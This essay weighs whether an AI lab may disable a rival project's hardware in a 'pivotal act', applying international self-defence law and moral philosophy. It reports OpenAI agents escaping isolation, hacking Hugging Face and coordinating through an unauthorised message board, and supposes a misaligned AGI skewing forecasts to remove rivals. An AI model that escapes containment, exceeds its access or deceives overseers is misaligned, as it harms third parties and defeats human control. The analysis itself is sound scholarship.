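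Some participants thought the comparison was weak because governments have more to fear from AI. One argued that Covid harmed people badly but mostly made states stronger, whereas an AI able to overthrow a government would threaten the people who decide on bans. Another pointed out that the United States had already restricted exports of AI training chips to China, a drastic and costly measure unlike anything done about gain-of-function research. The restrictions are good evidence that governments take AI seriously, but weaker evidence for a joint plan, because they were meant to hold back a rival whose agreement the plan would need.

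Looking back on the previous year, Wentworth wrote that he should lose some credit for his prediction because governments had moved slightly closer to stopping work on more capable AI, though he still did not expect a ban. Critch has encouraged people to reconsider their belief that some group can't be persuaded, since AI disasters are becoming easier to imagine. The escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 was an example of what he had in mind.

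A joint process could also start with something much smaller than pulse emitters. According to The News International, Musk has proposed that leading developers get one or two weeks to evaluate each other's models before launch, on the theory that a rival's inspection would keep a company honest. These evaluations would give outsiders some of the evidence Critch wants them to have, but would not cover a dangerous model that a company used internally and never launched.

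### Comparing the two routes

Wentworth's more important objection is that Critch lists the problems with one plan without comparing it with the other. He accepts that planning a unilateral act would cause trouble, but argues that the question is whether it would still reduce the chance of extinction by much more than trying for joint action. Critch replied that Wentworth was judging the act as if it could happen without anything leading up to it. Wentworth answered that even after rivals had reacted, aiming for a unilateral act made success more likely by "multiple orders of magnitude", which outweighed everything else.

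Three quantities make the disagreement clearer. Let *u* be the chance that a unilateral plan saves a world that would otherwise be lost, and *v* the same chance for a joint plan. Let *r* be the chance that the unilateral plan, by making others race, destroys a world that would otherwise have survived. The unilateral plan is better only if

*u* − *r* > *v*.

Suppose *u* is 5% and *v* is 1%. If *r* is 3 percentage points, the unilateral plan has a net benefit of 2 points, twice that of the joint plan. If *r* is above 4 points, the joint plan is better.

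A difference of orders of magnitude between *u* and *v*, as Wentworth describes, is decisive only if *u* is also well above *r*. If *u* is 0.1% and *v* is 0.001%, the unilateral plan is 100 times as likely to succeed, but an added risk of 0.1% cancels its entire benefit.

How large *r* can be depends on how likely the world is to survive without either plan. If that chance is only 2%, racing can lower it by at most 2 percentage points, so a unilateral plan with *u* at 5% and *v* at 1% is better however much racing it provokes. If the chance is 80%, racing could lower it by far more. This helps to explain why Yudkowsky, who thinks disaster is almost certain, worries less about provoking a race than a more hopeful person should.

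There is some evidence for each quantity, but nobody has measured any of them:

- The evidence on *v* is the best of the three, and it is mixed. Governments have regulated dangerous research and restricted chip exports, but they have not agreed to stop AI development together.
- For *r*, OpenAI's history suggests that fear of one controller speeds up the race. It cannot distinguish an added risk of 4 points from one of 0.4.
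- For *u* there is almost nothing, because nobody has tried. Stuxnet, a computer worm that sabotaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, destroyed roughly a tenth of those at one site. A pivotal act would have to reach nearly every laboratory in the world and keep working, though its authors would have an AGI to help them.

Wentworth's claim about orders of magnitude is therefore a judgement about two numbers, one of which is almost a pure guess.

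The two plans also overlap. A commenter on *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* said that a group with less technical ability needs more political ability, and vice versa, a framing Critch liked. Another warned that "Humanity should do X" is not a plan, since someone who cannot persuade the United Nations to act gains nothing by declaring that it is the UN's job.

One suggestion was to try both in turn. The laboratory would build a safe AGI, ask governments to stop other projects, and stop them itself if governments failed to act. With the invented figures, the joint attempt succeeds 1% of the time and the fallback 5% of the remaining 99%, which gives about 6% before subtracting *r*. Another participant warned that this could easily turn into a plan to strike, because the laboratory would decide when persuasion had failed. Rivals would have as much to fear as before. If governments knew about the fallback,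 the laboratory's request would also be a threat, and they might respond by seizing the laboratory.

### Acting without having planned to

The AI safety movement still has a similar division. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes it in a passage quoted in *Deontological bars should reference the actor's beliefs*. Some people want to help the least irresponsible laboratories win the race, and others want to pause or ban AI research. He thinks the movement can pursue both at once, although each side is a little nervous about the other.

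Alexander had suggested a compromise in a comment on Critch's first post. He agreed that founding a company to commit a pivotal act was not necessarily a good idea. But if well-meaning people found that they already had an AI capable of one, he thought perhaps they should use it. They could infer from their position that others were probably close behind and that existing regulation had failed to prevent such systems. He doubted that this norm would speed up the race, because bad people would ignore it and good people should be equally happy for any other good group to win.

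The compromise gives up some of *u* to reduce *r*. If lack of preparation cut *u* from 5% to 2%, and *r* fell to half a point, the net benefit would be 1.5 points, still better than the joint plan's 1 point. But *r* probably would not fall that far. If everyone knew the norm, B would expect A to strike as soon as it could, just as if A had planned it. OpenAI's founders all wanted AGI to go well for humanity, but they still cared which of them would control it.

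A laboratory is also unlikely to carry out a lasting act without planning for it. One commenter imagined an AI that spent a month finding flaws in common software and then produced something like Stuxnet. An unprepared team might manage that, but it would not be ready for the years of enforcement needed afterward.

Alexander recognised that a team might act before it was sure its own AI was safe. He thought the team could weigh that risk against the risk of waiting, and asked whether there was any reason to expect bias. One reason is that the team built one of the two systems it is comparing. If several teams make this judgement, a mistake by any one of them could lead to the use of an unsafe AI.

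Laboratory A is in the position Alexander describes. Suppose a strike has a 60% chance of permanently removing the danger from B, and an appeal to both governments has a 30% chance. The strike would cut the risk from 20% to 8%, and the appeal would cut it to 14%. But if B hears of the plan and rushes, its system might become 35% likely to kill everyone. Since the strike would fail 40% of the time, the remaining risk would then be 14%, the same as with the appeal. A could try to prevent this by keeping its plan secret, but then nobody outside A could check the estimates meant to justify the attack.

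## Whether a rival AI project could meet the legal test for striking first

If A destroyed B's hardware, it would be attacking property in another country. Article 2(4) of the UN Charter prohibits states from threatening or using force against each other. In the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data*, American law professors Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen list three exceptions: consent from the state where the force is used, authorisation from the UN Security Council, and self-defence under Article 51. B's government would hardly consent to an attack on a laboratory that had harmed nobody, and Security Council authorisation would be a collective decision. To strike on its own judgement, A's government would have to claim self-defence.

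Destroying hardware through a computer network probably counts as force. According to Corn and Jensen, many people argue that Stuxnet, the worm that wrecked Iranian centrifuges, was a use of force, although no state has said so. A's attack would have the same kind of effect on B's chips. Corn and Jensen think corrupting a rival's training data would probably not be force. In that case, A's government would not need to claim self-defence, though it might still break other rules.

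### Whether a state must wait for the first blow

Article 51 preserves the "inherent right" of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Some lawyers take the last words literally and conclude that a state may not use force in self-defence until it has been attacked. Deeks (2015), in *Taming the Doctrine of Pre-Emption*, names Ian Brownlie and Louis Henkin among them and gives their reasons: a clear rule is harder to abuse than a vague one, states should take threats to the Security Council before they mature, and if states may strike first, each may do so to forestall the other. A and B could easily end up in this last position, because B's government could argue that A's plan entitled it to strike first.

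Other lawyers stress the word "inherent". They argue that the right of self-defence is older than the Charter and always included the right to stop an attack that is about to happen, as expressed in the *Caroline* correspondence. The war crimes tribunals at Nuremberg and Tokyo cited the *Caroline* test. In 1967 Israel attacked Egypt's air force after Egypt massed troops on the border and closed the Straits of Tiran, and other states at the UN criticised Israel very little.

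Deeks considers the literal reading a minority view today. Roscini (2026), in *Assessing the Role of AI in Determining the Necessity and Proportionality*, is more cautious and writes that lawyers still dispute whether anticipatory self-defence is lawful. If it is, he would allow it only when the attack is unavoidable and so close that there is no time to try anything but force. He finds no basis for preventive force in Article 51 or in what states generally do and accept as law.

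On the literal reading, A's government has no case until B's system attacks somebody. On the more permissive reading, it might have a case earlier, but it would have to meet five conditions: an armed attack, a party entitled to respond, imminence, necessity and proportionality.

### An armed attack

In its 1986 ruling on American support for rebels in Nicaragua, the International Court of Justice held that an armed attack is a use of force that is serious in its scale and effects. The United States disagrees and treats any illegal use of force as an armed attack. Gill and Ducheine (2013), in *Anticipatory Self-Defense in the Cyber Context*, would count a computer attack as an armed attack if it caused significant physical damage or more than nominal casualties. They would also include an attack that crippled a state's essential functions for a long time, though they acknowledge that experts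 disagree sharply about this. Intrusion, data theft and sabotage of computer systems do not count unless they have such consequences.

An AI that killed everyone would meet any of these thresholds, but while B is still planning and training it, B is only doing research. Corn and Jensen considered a similar case, in which an American government worried about China's progress in AI, and concluded that China's development of AI was "extremely unlikely" to amount to an imminent armed attack. They had strategic competition in mind, and the risk of human extinction would give A's government a much stronger reason to worry. But training a dangerous system is still a different act from attacking someone with it.

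AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* argues, to the contrary, that pursuing total dominance through superintelligence can be an act of war, and that a rival who threatens to sabotage the project is therefore defending itself. But Article 51 refers to an armed attack, and a state can seek dominance for years without attacking anyone. The argument also applies more to A than to B, because A already has an AGI and is considering using it to control everyone else's computing. If the pursuit of dominance justified force, B's government could use force against A.

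B's engineers also do not want to hurt anyone, which may matter because lawyers disagree about whether an armed attack requires hostile intent. When Swiss artillery mistakenly fired five shells into Liechtenstein during an exercise in 1968, no state invoked the ban on the use of force. In the *Oil Platforms* case of 2003, the ICJ considered whether Iran had aimed its mines and a missile specifically at American ships. Lawyers who reject an intent requirement fear that it would let states pass off attacks as accidents.

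If an armed attack required hostile intent, an accident that killed millions could never count as one, however easily the laboratory could have prevented it. This is a good reason to judge AI disasters by their effects, but it does not make dangerous research an attack before a disaster happens. In 1986 the Chernobyl reactor spread radioactive fallout over much of Europe, and no government claimed that the Soviet Union had attacked its country. Governments that had known of the reactor's faults beforehand could have demanded repairs, but bombing the reactor would have been hard to defend as a response to an armed attack.

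At the escape stage there is an attack of some kind, so the question is whether it is serious enough. The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 would not have qualified, although it was a significant failure. OpenAI called it an "unprecedented cyber incident", according to *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026). Three outside investigators later spent a total of six days at OpenAI to find out how its agents had behaved. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a hack lasting several days, which the agents coordinated through an unauthorised message board. Roughly 700 agents took part, according to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026), although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another.

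Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents also got into other third parties' systems. But Gill and Ducheine exclude intrusion, and no deaths or wrecked equipment were reported. Self-defence also concerns attacks from outside a state's territory, and both OpenAI and Hugging Face are based in the United States. The break-in was therefore mainly a matter for American law. If B's system did the same thing across a border, A's government could protest and demand compensation, but it could lawfully respond with armed force only if the system began killing people, destroying equipment or, on the more disputed view, shutting down essential services for a long time.

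### Who may act, and against whom

Self-defence in international law is a right of states, and A is a company. If A attacked B without its own government's approval, it could not rely on Article 51. It would probably be committing a crime under the domestic law of both countries, and B's government would expect A's government to stop the attack.

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) includes a fictional story about how such an attack could go wrong. A robotics company shoots down foreign spy drones over its premises, then attacks drone facilities abroad without permission. When its own government sends the police, the executives fear for their lives and launch a covert cyberattack on the government, which responds with military force. The precedent outrages other robotics companies, and fighting breaks out between companies and governments in many countries.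 The spread of fighting is far-fetched, but A's own government could easily end up sending the police. It would also have to answer for an attack it had not chosen.

If A's government orders the attack or adopts it as its own, the attack becomes the state's act, and the state can then claim self-defence. But the government must be able to show that the conditions are met, so it would have to examine A's evidence instead of accepting A's estimate of 20%. It might find that A had overestimated the danger, or be more worried about A's own system.

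A's AGI has no right of self-defence of its own. Roscini accepts that an AI might one day decide to use force, but only if a human can interrupt it, because the operation would become unlawful if a peaceful solution became available or the Security Council stepped in. An AGI that disabled hardware for years and that no one could stop would break this rule even if the first strike had been lawful.

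B is a company too, which raises the question of whether A's government may defend itself against a non-state attacker. Gill and Ducheine say that a state's armed forces can certainly commit an armed attack, and so can an organised armed group under a state's control. Political sympathy or ordinary material support for a group does not make the state responsible. B's government has probably given B permits and perhaps subsidies, but it does not direct B's research, let alone the actions of an escaped system.

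Acceptance is growing that a group acting independently can also commit an armed attack, a view Gill and Ducheine favour. O'Connell, Tams and Tladi (2019), in *Self-Defence against Non-State Actors*, call the matter one of the major debates in contemporary international law. The *Caroline* case offers A's government some support, because the steamer was carrying supplies for Canadian rebels and not for the United States. But even lawyers who accept self-defence against armed groups have in mind people with weapons and a purpose. An escaped AI may have no members or headquarters, and a laboratory that has lost control of its system is more like another victim than an armed group.

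At the escape stage, A's government might not need to settle any of this. B's government would also be in danger, and could switch off the hardware or ask A's government for help. Its consent would make the operation lawful without any claim of self-defence. If it refused consent, Roscini's account of proportionality would still limit the response to the attacker, so A's government could not destroy the host state's infrastructure unless the attacker was using it or the state was responsible for the attack.

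### Imminence

Under the *Caroline* formula, the need to act must leave "no moment for deliberation". A has up to nine months to deliberate at the planning stage, and probably still has weeks or months during training. Deeks adds that a state must be virtually certain that an attack will happen, and of its time, place and author. A itself puts the risk at only 20%, which is far from virtual certainty.

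The formula is very strict, and the political scientist Michael Doyle has pointed out that hardly any use of force in history would satisfy it. It also suits computer attacks poorly, because finished code can be launched in an instant and a state that waits for the launch will act too late. The *Tallinn Manual*, an influential restatement of the law on cyber operations, reports that most of its experts therefore preferred the broader reading, under which a state may act in the "last window of opportunity" to stop an attack.

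This reading favours A most. If B's system could copy itself to thousands of other computers as soon as it became capable enough, the last chance to stop it might come during training, before it had attacked anybody. Deeks reports a similar argument from Christopher Greenwood, a former ICJ judge, who thinks an attack with weapons of mass destruction can count as imminent earlier than an ordinary one, because waiting is so risky and nobody could protect the population once the attack had begun. Both reasons apply even more strongly to a system that might kill everyone.

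But the last-window reading changes only how early a state may act. As Deeks describes it, the other side must still have the capacity and intent to attack, and the threatened state needs a high degree of certainty. A state could bomb a weapons store if it had concrete intelligence that the owner was about to give nuclear weapons to terrorists, but not because it worried that the owner might do so someday. A's 20% is more like that worry. B's engineers don't intend to attack, and at the planning stage they don't have the capacity to either.

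It would also be hard to recognise the last chance. Axios reports that OpenAI had several warnings in the weeks before the Hugging Face break-in that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments, but missed some and failed to act on others. A foreign government with less information would find it even harder to tell when B's system was about to escape. A's supporters could take this as a reason to strike early, but they could also argue on almost any day of the training that the last chance was passing, and nobody could prove them wrong.

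### Osirak and the preventive doctrine of 2002

Israel used a last-chance argument in June 1981, after bombing Osirak, a nuclear reactor under construction in Iraq. It said it had to act before the reactor started up, because bombing it later would have spread radioactive fallout over Baghdad. The Security Council unanimously condemned the attack in Resolution 487 as a clear violation of the Charter and said Iraq was entitled to redress. Deeks explains that states criticised Israel partly because they did not believe Iraq's programme had become a tangible threat to use force, let alone an imminent attack.

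Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor is probably the closest precedent for the two-laboratory case. In both, a state fears what a foreign project will make possible, believes it must act before a technical milestone, and can destroy the project with a single raid. B has a better claim to protection than Iraq had, because B's government is not preparing a weapon to use against A's government. But unlike a nuclear reactor, B's system might attack without anyone deciding that it should.

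Israel's next raid on a reactor met a very different reaction. In September 2007 it bombed a nearly complete reactor near al Kibar in Syria, and there was almost no international criticism. Syria was still some way from producing material for a weapon, so this attack did not satisfy the *Caroline* formula either. Deeks gives several possible reasons for the difference:

- Iraq had built its reactor openly and let international inspectors visit, while Syria had built in secret with help from North Korea.
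- The Iraqi reactor could have served peaceful purposes. The CIA published a video and held a briefing to show that the Syrian one was designed to produce plutonium suitable for weapons.
- States may have become more willing to accept early force against weapons of mass destruction, though Deeks warns that one case cannot prove it.

If the first two reasons matter, B could protect itself by letting inspectors in. A laboratory that trained its system openly, with outside evaluators on site, would be in Iraq's position. A secret project in an isolated state would be closer to Syria's, and other governments might not object if someone destroyed it. But their silence would not make the attack lawful, since governments have many reasons to say nothing.

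The United States made the broadest claim in its National Security Strategy of 2002, a year after the attacks of 11 September. It did not rule out using force before an attack "even if uncertainty remains as to the time and place". It argued that terrorists and hostile states with weapons of mass destruction might strike without warning, and that the results could be too devastating to risk. This argument is almost exactly A's, and would permit a strike even at the planning stage. The doctrine did not become law. The international lawyer Christian Tams records that most states responded by confirming that self-defence was lawful only against attacks that were under way or imminent.

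Caution about permitting first strikes makes sense. If the law let one government strike because of an uncertain danger, every government that distrusted a foreign laboratory could do the same. If ten countries each had a leading project, each government could claim the right to attack the other nine projects.

### The strikes on Iran

Israel began a campaign against Iran's nuclear and missile programmes on 13 June 2025. Some defenders of the campaign said that Israel and Iran were already at war or, if not, that Iran's progress towards nuclear weapons was an imminent threat. Later that month, the international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller argued in an article that Roscini cites that the last-window test is not the law and should not be. Even under the test as Deeks describes it, Israel would have needed to show that Iran had both the intent and the capacity to attack.

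The United States and Israel attacked Iran together on 28 February 2026. Marco Rubio, the US Secretary of State, told reporters two days later that the threat to the United States had been imminent. He said Israel was about to attack Iran, Iran would respond by attacking American forces, and "we were not going to sit there and absorb a blow". President Trump contradicted this account within hours.

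Eliav Lieblich examined Rubio's argument in Just Security's *Double Preemption, Imminence, and the U.S. Attack Against Iran* (2026). In ordinary anticipatory self-defence, a state has to predict what one other party will do. The United States relied on two predictions, that Israel would attack Iran and that Iran would retaliate against Americans. This alone makes Lieblich doubt that the law should recognise such a claim, because a claim based on even one uncertain prediction already has doubtful standing in law.

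A's case also rests on two predictions: that B will finish its system and that the system will then attack people. If there is an 80% chance that B succeeds and a 25% chance that a finished system kills everyone, the combined risk is 20%. That risk would therefore fall if somebody persuaded B to stop or if B learned to make its system safe.

Lieblich's second objection is that the defender may be contributing to the danger. He imagines a woman who expects a man to shoot her if somebody else attacks him. If she is helping that attacker, she cannot shoot the man first and call it self-defence. She must stop helping and use any influence she has over the attacker to prevent the attack. The United States had planned the strikes with Israel for months and was Israel's main weapons supplier, so Lieblich concludes that Rubio's argument fails.

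A might have a similar problem. Suppose B is cutting corners because it has heard that A plans to disable B's hardware. A's plan is then one cause of the danger A wants to prevent, so A would have to give up the plan or credibly promise B safety before claiming that force was the only option left. Lieblich's argument would not apply if B were careless for reasons unrelated to A.

The American government later relied on different grounds. *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (Jewish Virtual Library, April 2026) presents the strikes as the latest round of an armed conflict already in progress. The United States said it was defending itself and, at Israel's request, Israel. This argument avoids much of the dispute about imminence, because a state already under attack does not have to wait for a new one. *Three independent justifications for the U.S./Israeli operations against Iran* also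 answers critics who saw no evidence that Iran had been about to attack, citing the Pentagon's *Law of War Manual*, which recognises a right to respond to imminent attacks.

A's government could use the argument from an ongoing conflict only if it was already fighting B's. It might do better to admit that the attack was illegal and argue that it was still right. Yuval Shany and Amichai Cohen consider something like this in an article on reactions to the war, listed in Just Security's *U.S.-Israel-Iran War*. They ask in the title whether the idea of "illegal but legitimate" force or a "law of self-preservation" is reawakening. Whether an illegal strike could be right is a moral question that depends partly on why imminence should matter.

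### Whether an AI could judge the threat

A might answer that its AGI can predict B's behaviour far better than any government could. In *Embodied Artificial Intelligence and Jus ad Bellum Necessity*, Grimal and Pollard argue for a related change in the law that would let a sufficiently capable AI authorise force against a grave threat that is not yet imminent. They admit that the proposal is highly controversial.

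They first note that an early strike is hard to call a last resort. In their example, an AI in 2021 foresees a threat that may not appear until 2029. In 2021 there will nearly always be something else to try, so they propose that the AI instead forecast the situation in 2029 and determine whether force would be the last resort then. They compare this to a chess program that has calculated every move to the end of the game. The AI would also consider what would happen after the war, and it could strike early if that was likely to cause less harm than waiting. They think this could protect civilians better than the present law, under which a state may have to wait until a much bloodier war has become unavoidable.

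The proposal would allow A to strike at the planning stage. A's AGI would predict that B's system would escape in nine months, that nobody could stop it by then, and that destroying some hardware now would do far less damage.

Roscini replies that this mistakes probability for certainty. Chess has two players and a fixed set of moves, whereas international politics has no such limits. An AI can describe possible futures, but it cannot know which one will happen. He adds that an attack several years away leaves more time for peaceful solutions, so even a perfect forecast would not prove that force was necessary. The same reasoning applies to rival AI projects. If A's AGI could foresee how B's system would fail, A could send B the explanation and B could fix it.

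An AI would also have very little evidence to learn from. States have committed relatively few armed attacks since 1945, in widely differing circumstances, and no AI has ever caused human extinction. False alarms would therefore be a serious problem. Suppose an AI examined 100 laboratories, two of which were going to cause a catastrophe. If it identified both and wrongly accused 10% of the others, it would name about 12 laboratories, about ten of them harmless.

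Roscini thinks AI could be useful for estimating whether sanctions would work, running through possible responses to a crisis, and predicting the damage from a strike. But he doubts that anyone can translate a standard such as "reasonably available" into computer code, and he warns that officials may approve whatever a system recommends. He would not accept a system's estimate that an attack was 90% likely without at least seeing the grounds for it. He also wonders whether an AI would have shown the same restraint as a Soviet submarine officer in 1962, who refused to agree to launch a nuclear torpedo while American depth charges were exploding nearby, because he was not convinced that war had begun.

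A's AGI might also be a biased judge. If it is slightly misaligned, it might have its own reasons for wanting no rivals, and forecasting that B was about to destroy the world would be an effective way to get people to remove B. A believes its system is trustworthy, but B's government and every other state would have to rely on A's assurance.

### Necessity

Even an armed attack justifies armed force only if the defending state has no reasonable peaceful alternative. This requirement is called necessity. (A separate plea of the same name matters mainly for acts short of armed force.) According to Roscini, the alternatives include negotiation, economic sanctions, police action and defensive measures on computer networks. The state does not have to try those it can reasonably expect to fail. The ICJ described the necessity requirement in *Oil Platforms* as "strict and objective", so A's sincere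 belief that it had no choice would not be enough.

At the planning stage A has many alternatives. It could give B its alignment method, show B's government the evidence, or ask for inspections before training begins. A's government could offer B's government something in return for a delay, or threaten to cut off B's supply of chips. Any of these might fail, but with nine months left A could hardly be sure that all of them would.

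Some alternatives to force remain during training. B can pause at any time, and its government can order it to. OpenAI's decision to pause some development after the Hugging Face break-in shows that a company may stop voluntarily once it has clear evidence of a problem. A's argument would be strongest if B had seen such evidence and carried on, B's government had refused to intervene, and only days remained. These facts would remove the most obvious objection to using force, but the research would still not be an armed attack.

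If an attack is already under way, lawyers presume that peaceful means are inadequate. A's government would still have to show that destroying B's hardware would help. If the system had already spread to computers in thirty countries, the original machines might no longer matter, and destroying them would then not be defensive. In the Nicaragua case, the ICJ found the American measures unnecessary partly because they began months after El Salvador's government had repulsed the main rebel offensive. A state that destroyed B's data centre after the escape was over could face the same criticism, and its action would look more like punishment than defence.

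The right of self-defence also lapses while the Security Council is taking effective measures. If the Council responded to an escape by organising a shutdown that worked, A's government would have to stop its own operation.

### Proportionality

Lawyers measure proportionality in two ways. One compares the response with the attack. In *Oil Platforms*, the ICJ found an American operation disproportionate. A mine had damaged one American warship without killing anyone, and the United States had responded by destroying two Iranian frigates and other vessels and aircraft. Most scholars now compare the response with its purpose, as does Roscini. On this view, a state may do only what is needed to stop the attack, but that may cause more damage than the attack has so far.

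Disabling B's hardware could pass both tests at the escape stage, because it would injure no one and would target the source of the attack. Before then, A's government would have to estimate the scale of an attack that had not happened, and Roscini requires a reasonable expectation that goes beyond speculation. The laws of war also forbid attacks on civilian objects, even when self-defence seems to require them. A data centre running an AI that was killing people might be a military target, but one training a commercial model would normally be civilian.

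A true pivotal act would have to reach much further, to every machine in the world that could train a dangerous system. A's best argument for this comes from the ICJ's 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons. The court could not rule out that using them might be lawful in an extreme case where a state's survival was at stake. A might argue that if everyone's survival were at stake, disabling all the world's advanced chips without injuring anyone would be moderate by comparison.

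But the owners of most of those chips are not attacking anyone. Defensive force must in principle be confined to the places the attack comes from. When Uganda responded to cross-border raids by seizing airports and towns hundreds of kilometres inside the Democratic Republic of the Congo, the ICJ found this disproportionate. A would be disabling computers, including some that hospitals depended on, in countries that had no connection with B.

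The response must also end when the attack does. In the Nicaragua case, the ICJ criticised American operations for continuing long after any attack by Nicaragua could reasonably have been expected. A's plan would require years of forcible enforcement, mostly against laboratories that did not exist when the enforcement began.

The law allows a state to answer a series of small attacks with one larger response. According to Gill and Ducheine, however, the attacks must come from the same attacker, be aimed at the same target, and be reasonably connected in time and place. A therefore could not treat all these laboratories as one continuing threat, because B and a start-up founded five years later on another continent do not meet these conditions. Dividing the campaign into many small strikes would not help A either, because the ICJ considered the whole American operation in *Oil Platforms*,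 not each attack by itself.

### The three stages compared

The table shows how the five conditions apply to the two-laboratory case, assuming that A's government carries out the strike and that anticipatory self-defence is lawful.

| Condition | Planning stage | Training stage | Escape stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armed attack | No. B is only preparing to do research. | No. B is taking a risk but is not attacking anyone. | Only if the system causes deaths, serious physical damage or perhaps long disruption of essential services. The Hugging Face break-in would not count. |
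| Who may act, and against whom | A's government, but not A or its AGI. B is a private company. | The same as at the planning stage. | A's government, if the law allows self-defence against an attacker that is not a state. With the consent of B's government, it needs no such claim. |
| Imminence | No, except under the rejected doctrine of 2002. | No under the *Caroline* formula. Arguable near the end on the last-window reading, but a 20% risk is too uncertain. | Yes. The attack has begun. |
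| Necessity | No. There are up to nine months for peaceful means. | Probably not, unless B and its government have refused to stop and almost no time remains. | Probably, if destroying B's hardware would still stop the attack. |
| Proportionality: B's hardware | No. There is no attack to repel. | Doubtful. A can only guess at the scale of the attack, and the hardware is probably civilian. | Yes, if the strike stays within what is needed to stop the attack. |
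| Proportionality: all the world's hardware | No. | No. | No, except for machines that the escaped system is using. |

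## Whether morality requires a threat to be imminent

Before the escape stage, the law gives A's government no right to strike. A could accept that this is the law and still think it is morally wrong, because a rule that makes people wait until nothing can save them seems to defeat the purpose of self-defence. Whether A is right depends on what the imminence condition is for.

### Two accounts of imminence

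On one account, imminence matters only as a sign that force is necessary. If an attack is seconds away, the victim has no time to call the police or negotiate, so force is probably the only protection left. But force can also be necessary before an attack is imminent, and in those cases the imminence requirement should not apply. Allhoff (2019), in *Self-Defense Without Imminence*, would drop the requirement because it forbids force even where force is the victim's only defence.

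The legal scholar Paul Robinson gives the example of a kidnapper who tells his captive that he will kill him in a week. Each morning, when the kidnapper brings food, the captive has a chance to kill him and escape. Few people would say the captive must wait until the kidnapper is about to kill him.

In *Defending Imminence* (2004), Kimberly Ferzan argues that imminence matters in itself. She regards self-defence as a right to respond to aggression, which requires an act. In her view, the other party does not forfeit its protection against force until it begins an aggressive act, however badly the defender needs to move first. Robinson's captive may act early because the kidnapping is already an attack on him.

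To show that necessity is not enough, Ferzan imagines a man who is having an affair with his friend's wife. The friend is jealous, carries a gun and is a quick shot. The man reasonably believes his friend will eventually find out and shoot him, and that he will be unable to defend himself then. If necessity were enough, the man could justifiably kill his friend today, even though the friend does not yet want to hurt anyone. At the planning stage, B is in much the same position as the friend.

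Ferzan's account does not require the attack to be seconds away. In an example she takes from Robert Schopp, two hikers are crossing a desert, and one has repeatedly tried to kill the other. He now walks ahead with a box of rat poison, vowing to poison the next water hole. The other hiker has a sprained ankle and almost no water, and can stop him only by shooting him now. Ferzan would allow the shooting because the threats and earlier attempts already amount to aggression. On this account, whether A may act depends more on what B has done than on how many days are left.

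A might still have a justification other than self-defence, since people sometimes have to harm someone who threatens nobody in order to prevent something worse. The law is much less willing to accept this justification. In 1884 an English court rejected it as a defence for two shipwrecked sailors who had killed and eaten a cabin boy to stay alive. In an American case, a shipowner reasonably kept his boat tied to a dock during a storm, but had to pay for the damage to the dock. If A's attack were justified only as the lesser evil, A would similarly have to pay B for the hardware.

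### Arguments about preventive war

The philosopher Michael Walzer proposed a compromise in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) that would let a state strike first against a "sufficient threat". Such a threat requires an evident intention to injure, active preparation that makes the intention dangerous, and a situation in which waiting greatly increases the risk. This standard would permit Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967 but not a war against a neighbour that is merely growing stronger. Huntsman (2018), in *Just Strike*, a Walzer-influenced guide for military commanders, accepts the last-window reading of imminence but also requires a justified belief that an unjust aggressor is poised to attack. B meets neither standard because its engineers do not intend to injure anyone.

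David Luban, in a passage Ferzan quotes, objects that allowing preventive war would make war "too ordinary". States constantly decide which weapons to develop, which alliances to join and where to station troops, and under a preventive doctrine any of these decisions could start a war. A decision to fund AI research could too. David Rodin adds that people who have not attacked anyone keep their right not to be attacked, and that nobody can predict the results of a war well enough to justify it by its consequences. The objection about prediction is weaker against a single raid on machines than against an invasion, but it applies fully to years of worldwide enforcement.

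Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane replied in 2004 that institutions could make preventive force safer. A state would have to present its evidence to the UN Security Council before acting. If the Council blocked the action, the state could take its case to a coalition of democracies. An impartial body would review the action afterwards. The state would pay compensation if it turned out to be wrong, and the states that had opposed it would share the costs if it was right.

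These checks would discourage A from exaggerating. However, the review would be harder than it was after the Iraq war, when inspectors searched for the weapons and found none. Destroying B's hardware might destroy the system, and then nobody could find out whether it would have killed anyone. The reviewers would have to rely on B's safety tests and on what A knew when it acted.

Michael Doyle has proposed laws and institutions for dealing with serious threats that are not yet imminent. In *Comment on Michael Doyle's Tanner Lectures*, the philosopher Jeff McMahan agrees with most of the proposals but thinks Doyle largely overlooks an important moral constraint. Even a full set of procedures could approve an attack on people who had done nothing to deserve one.

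### Whether B's engineers have forfeited protection

McMahan, in *Preventive War and the Killing of the Innocent*, points out that all defence is preventive, because nobody can defend against harm that has already happened. Even someone in the middle of an attack might repent or collapse with a kidney stone. He therefore doubts that timing can separate permissible force from impermissible force. He focuses instead on liability. A person who is morally responsible for an unjust threat is liable to force, which means that using force against him does not wrong him.

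Two of his examples show the difference:

- A five-year-old has a rare combination of genes that gives him a greater than 99% chance of becoming a serial killer. He has committed no crime. It may be permissible to keep him away from other people for life, but this would wrong him, and society would owe him compensation.
- You are about to be paralysed for a time by an illness, and your enemy has written detailed plans to kill you while you are helpless. The police do not believe you. He is already responsible for the danger you are in, so you may kill him first if there is no other way to survive.

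McMahan would allow you to kill an enemy who had formed a firm intention to attack but had made no plans. Ferzan disagrees, because people often abandon their intentions.

B's engineers differ from both the child and the enemy because they don't want to kill anyone but have done something that may be dangerous by training the system. On McMahan's view, their liability depends on whether they are responsible for the risk. If B's own tests suggest a 20% chance that the system will kill everyone, and B continues, it is knowingly endangering eight billion people who have not agreed to the risk. This is reckless, so B would have little ground to complain about losing its hardware. If B has tested carefully and has good evidence that the risk is tiny, it bears little responsibility, even if A turns out to be right.

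Responsibility also varies within the laboratory. A manager who hid a failed safety test is more responsible than a new employee who never heard of the test. McMahan makes a similar point about conscripts who do not know that their government is planning an unjust war. He thinks preventive war is rarely justified, partly because it would mostly kill such people, and this is one of his main reasons. A avoids much of this problem by attacking only machines, since slight responsibility may be enough to make someone liable to lose a computer. But B's customers, who have no responsibility, may be using the same machines.

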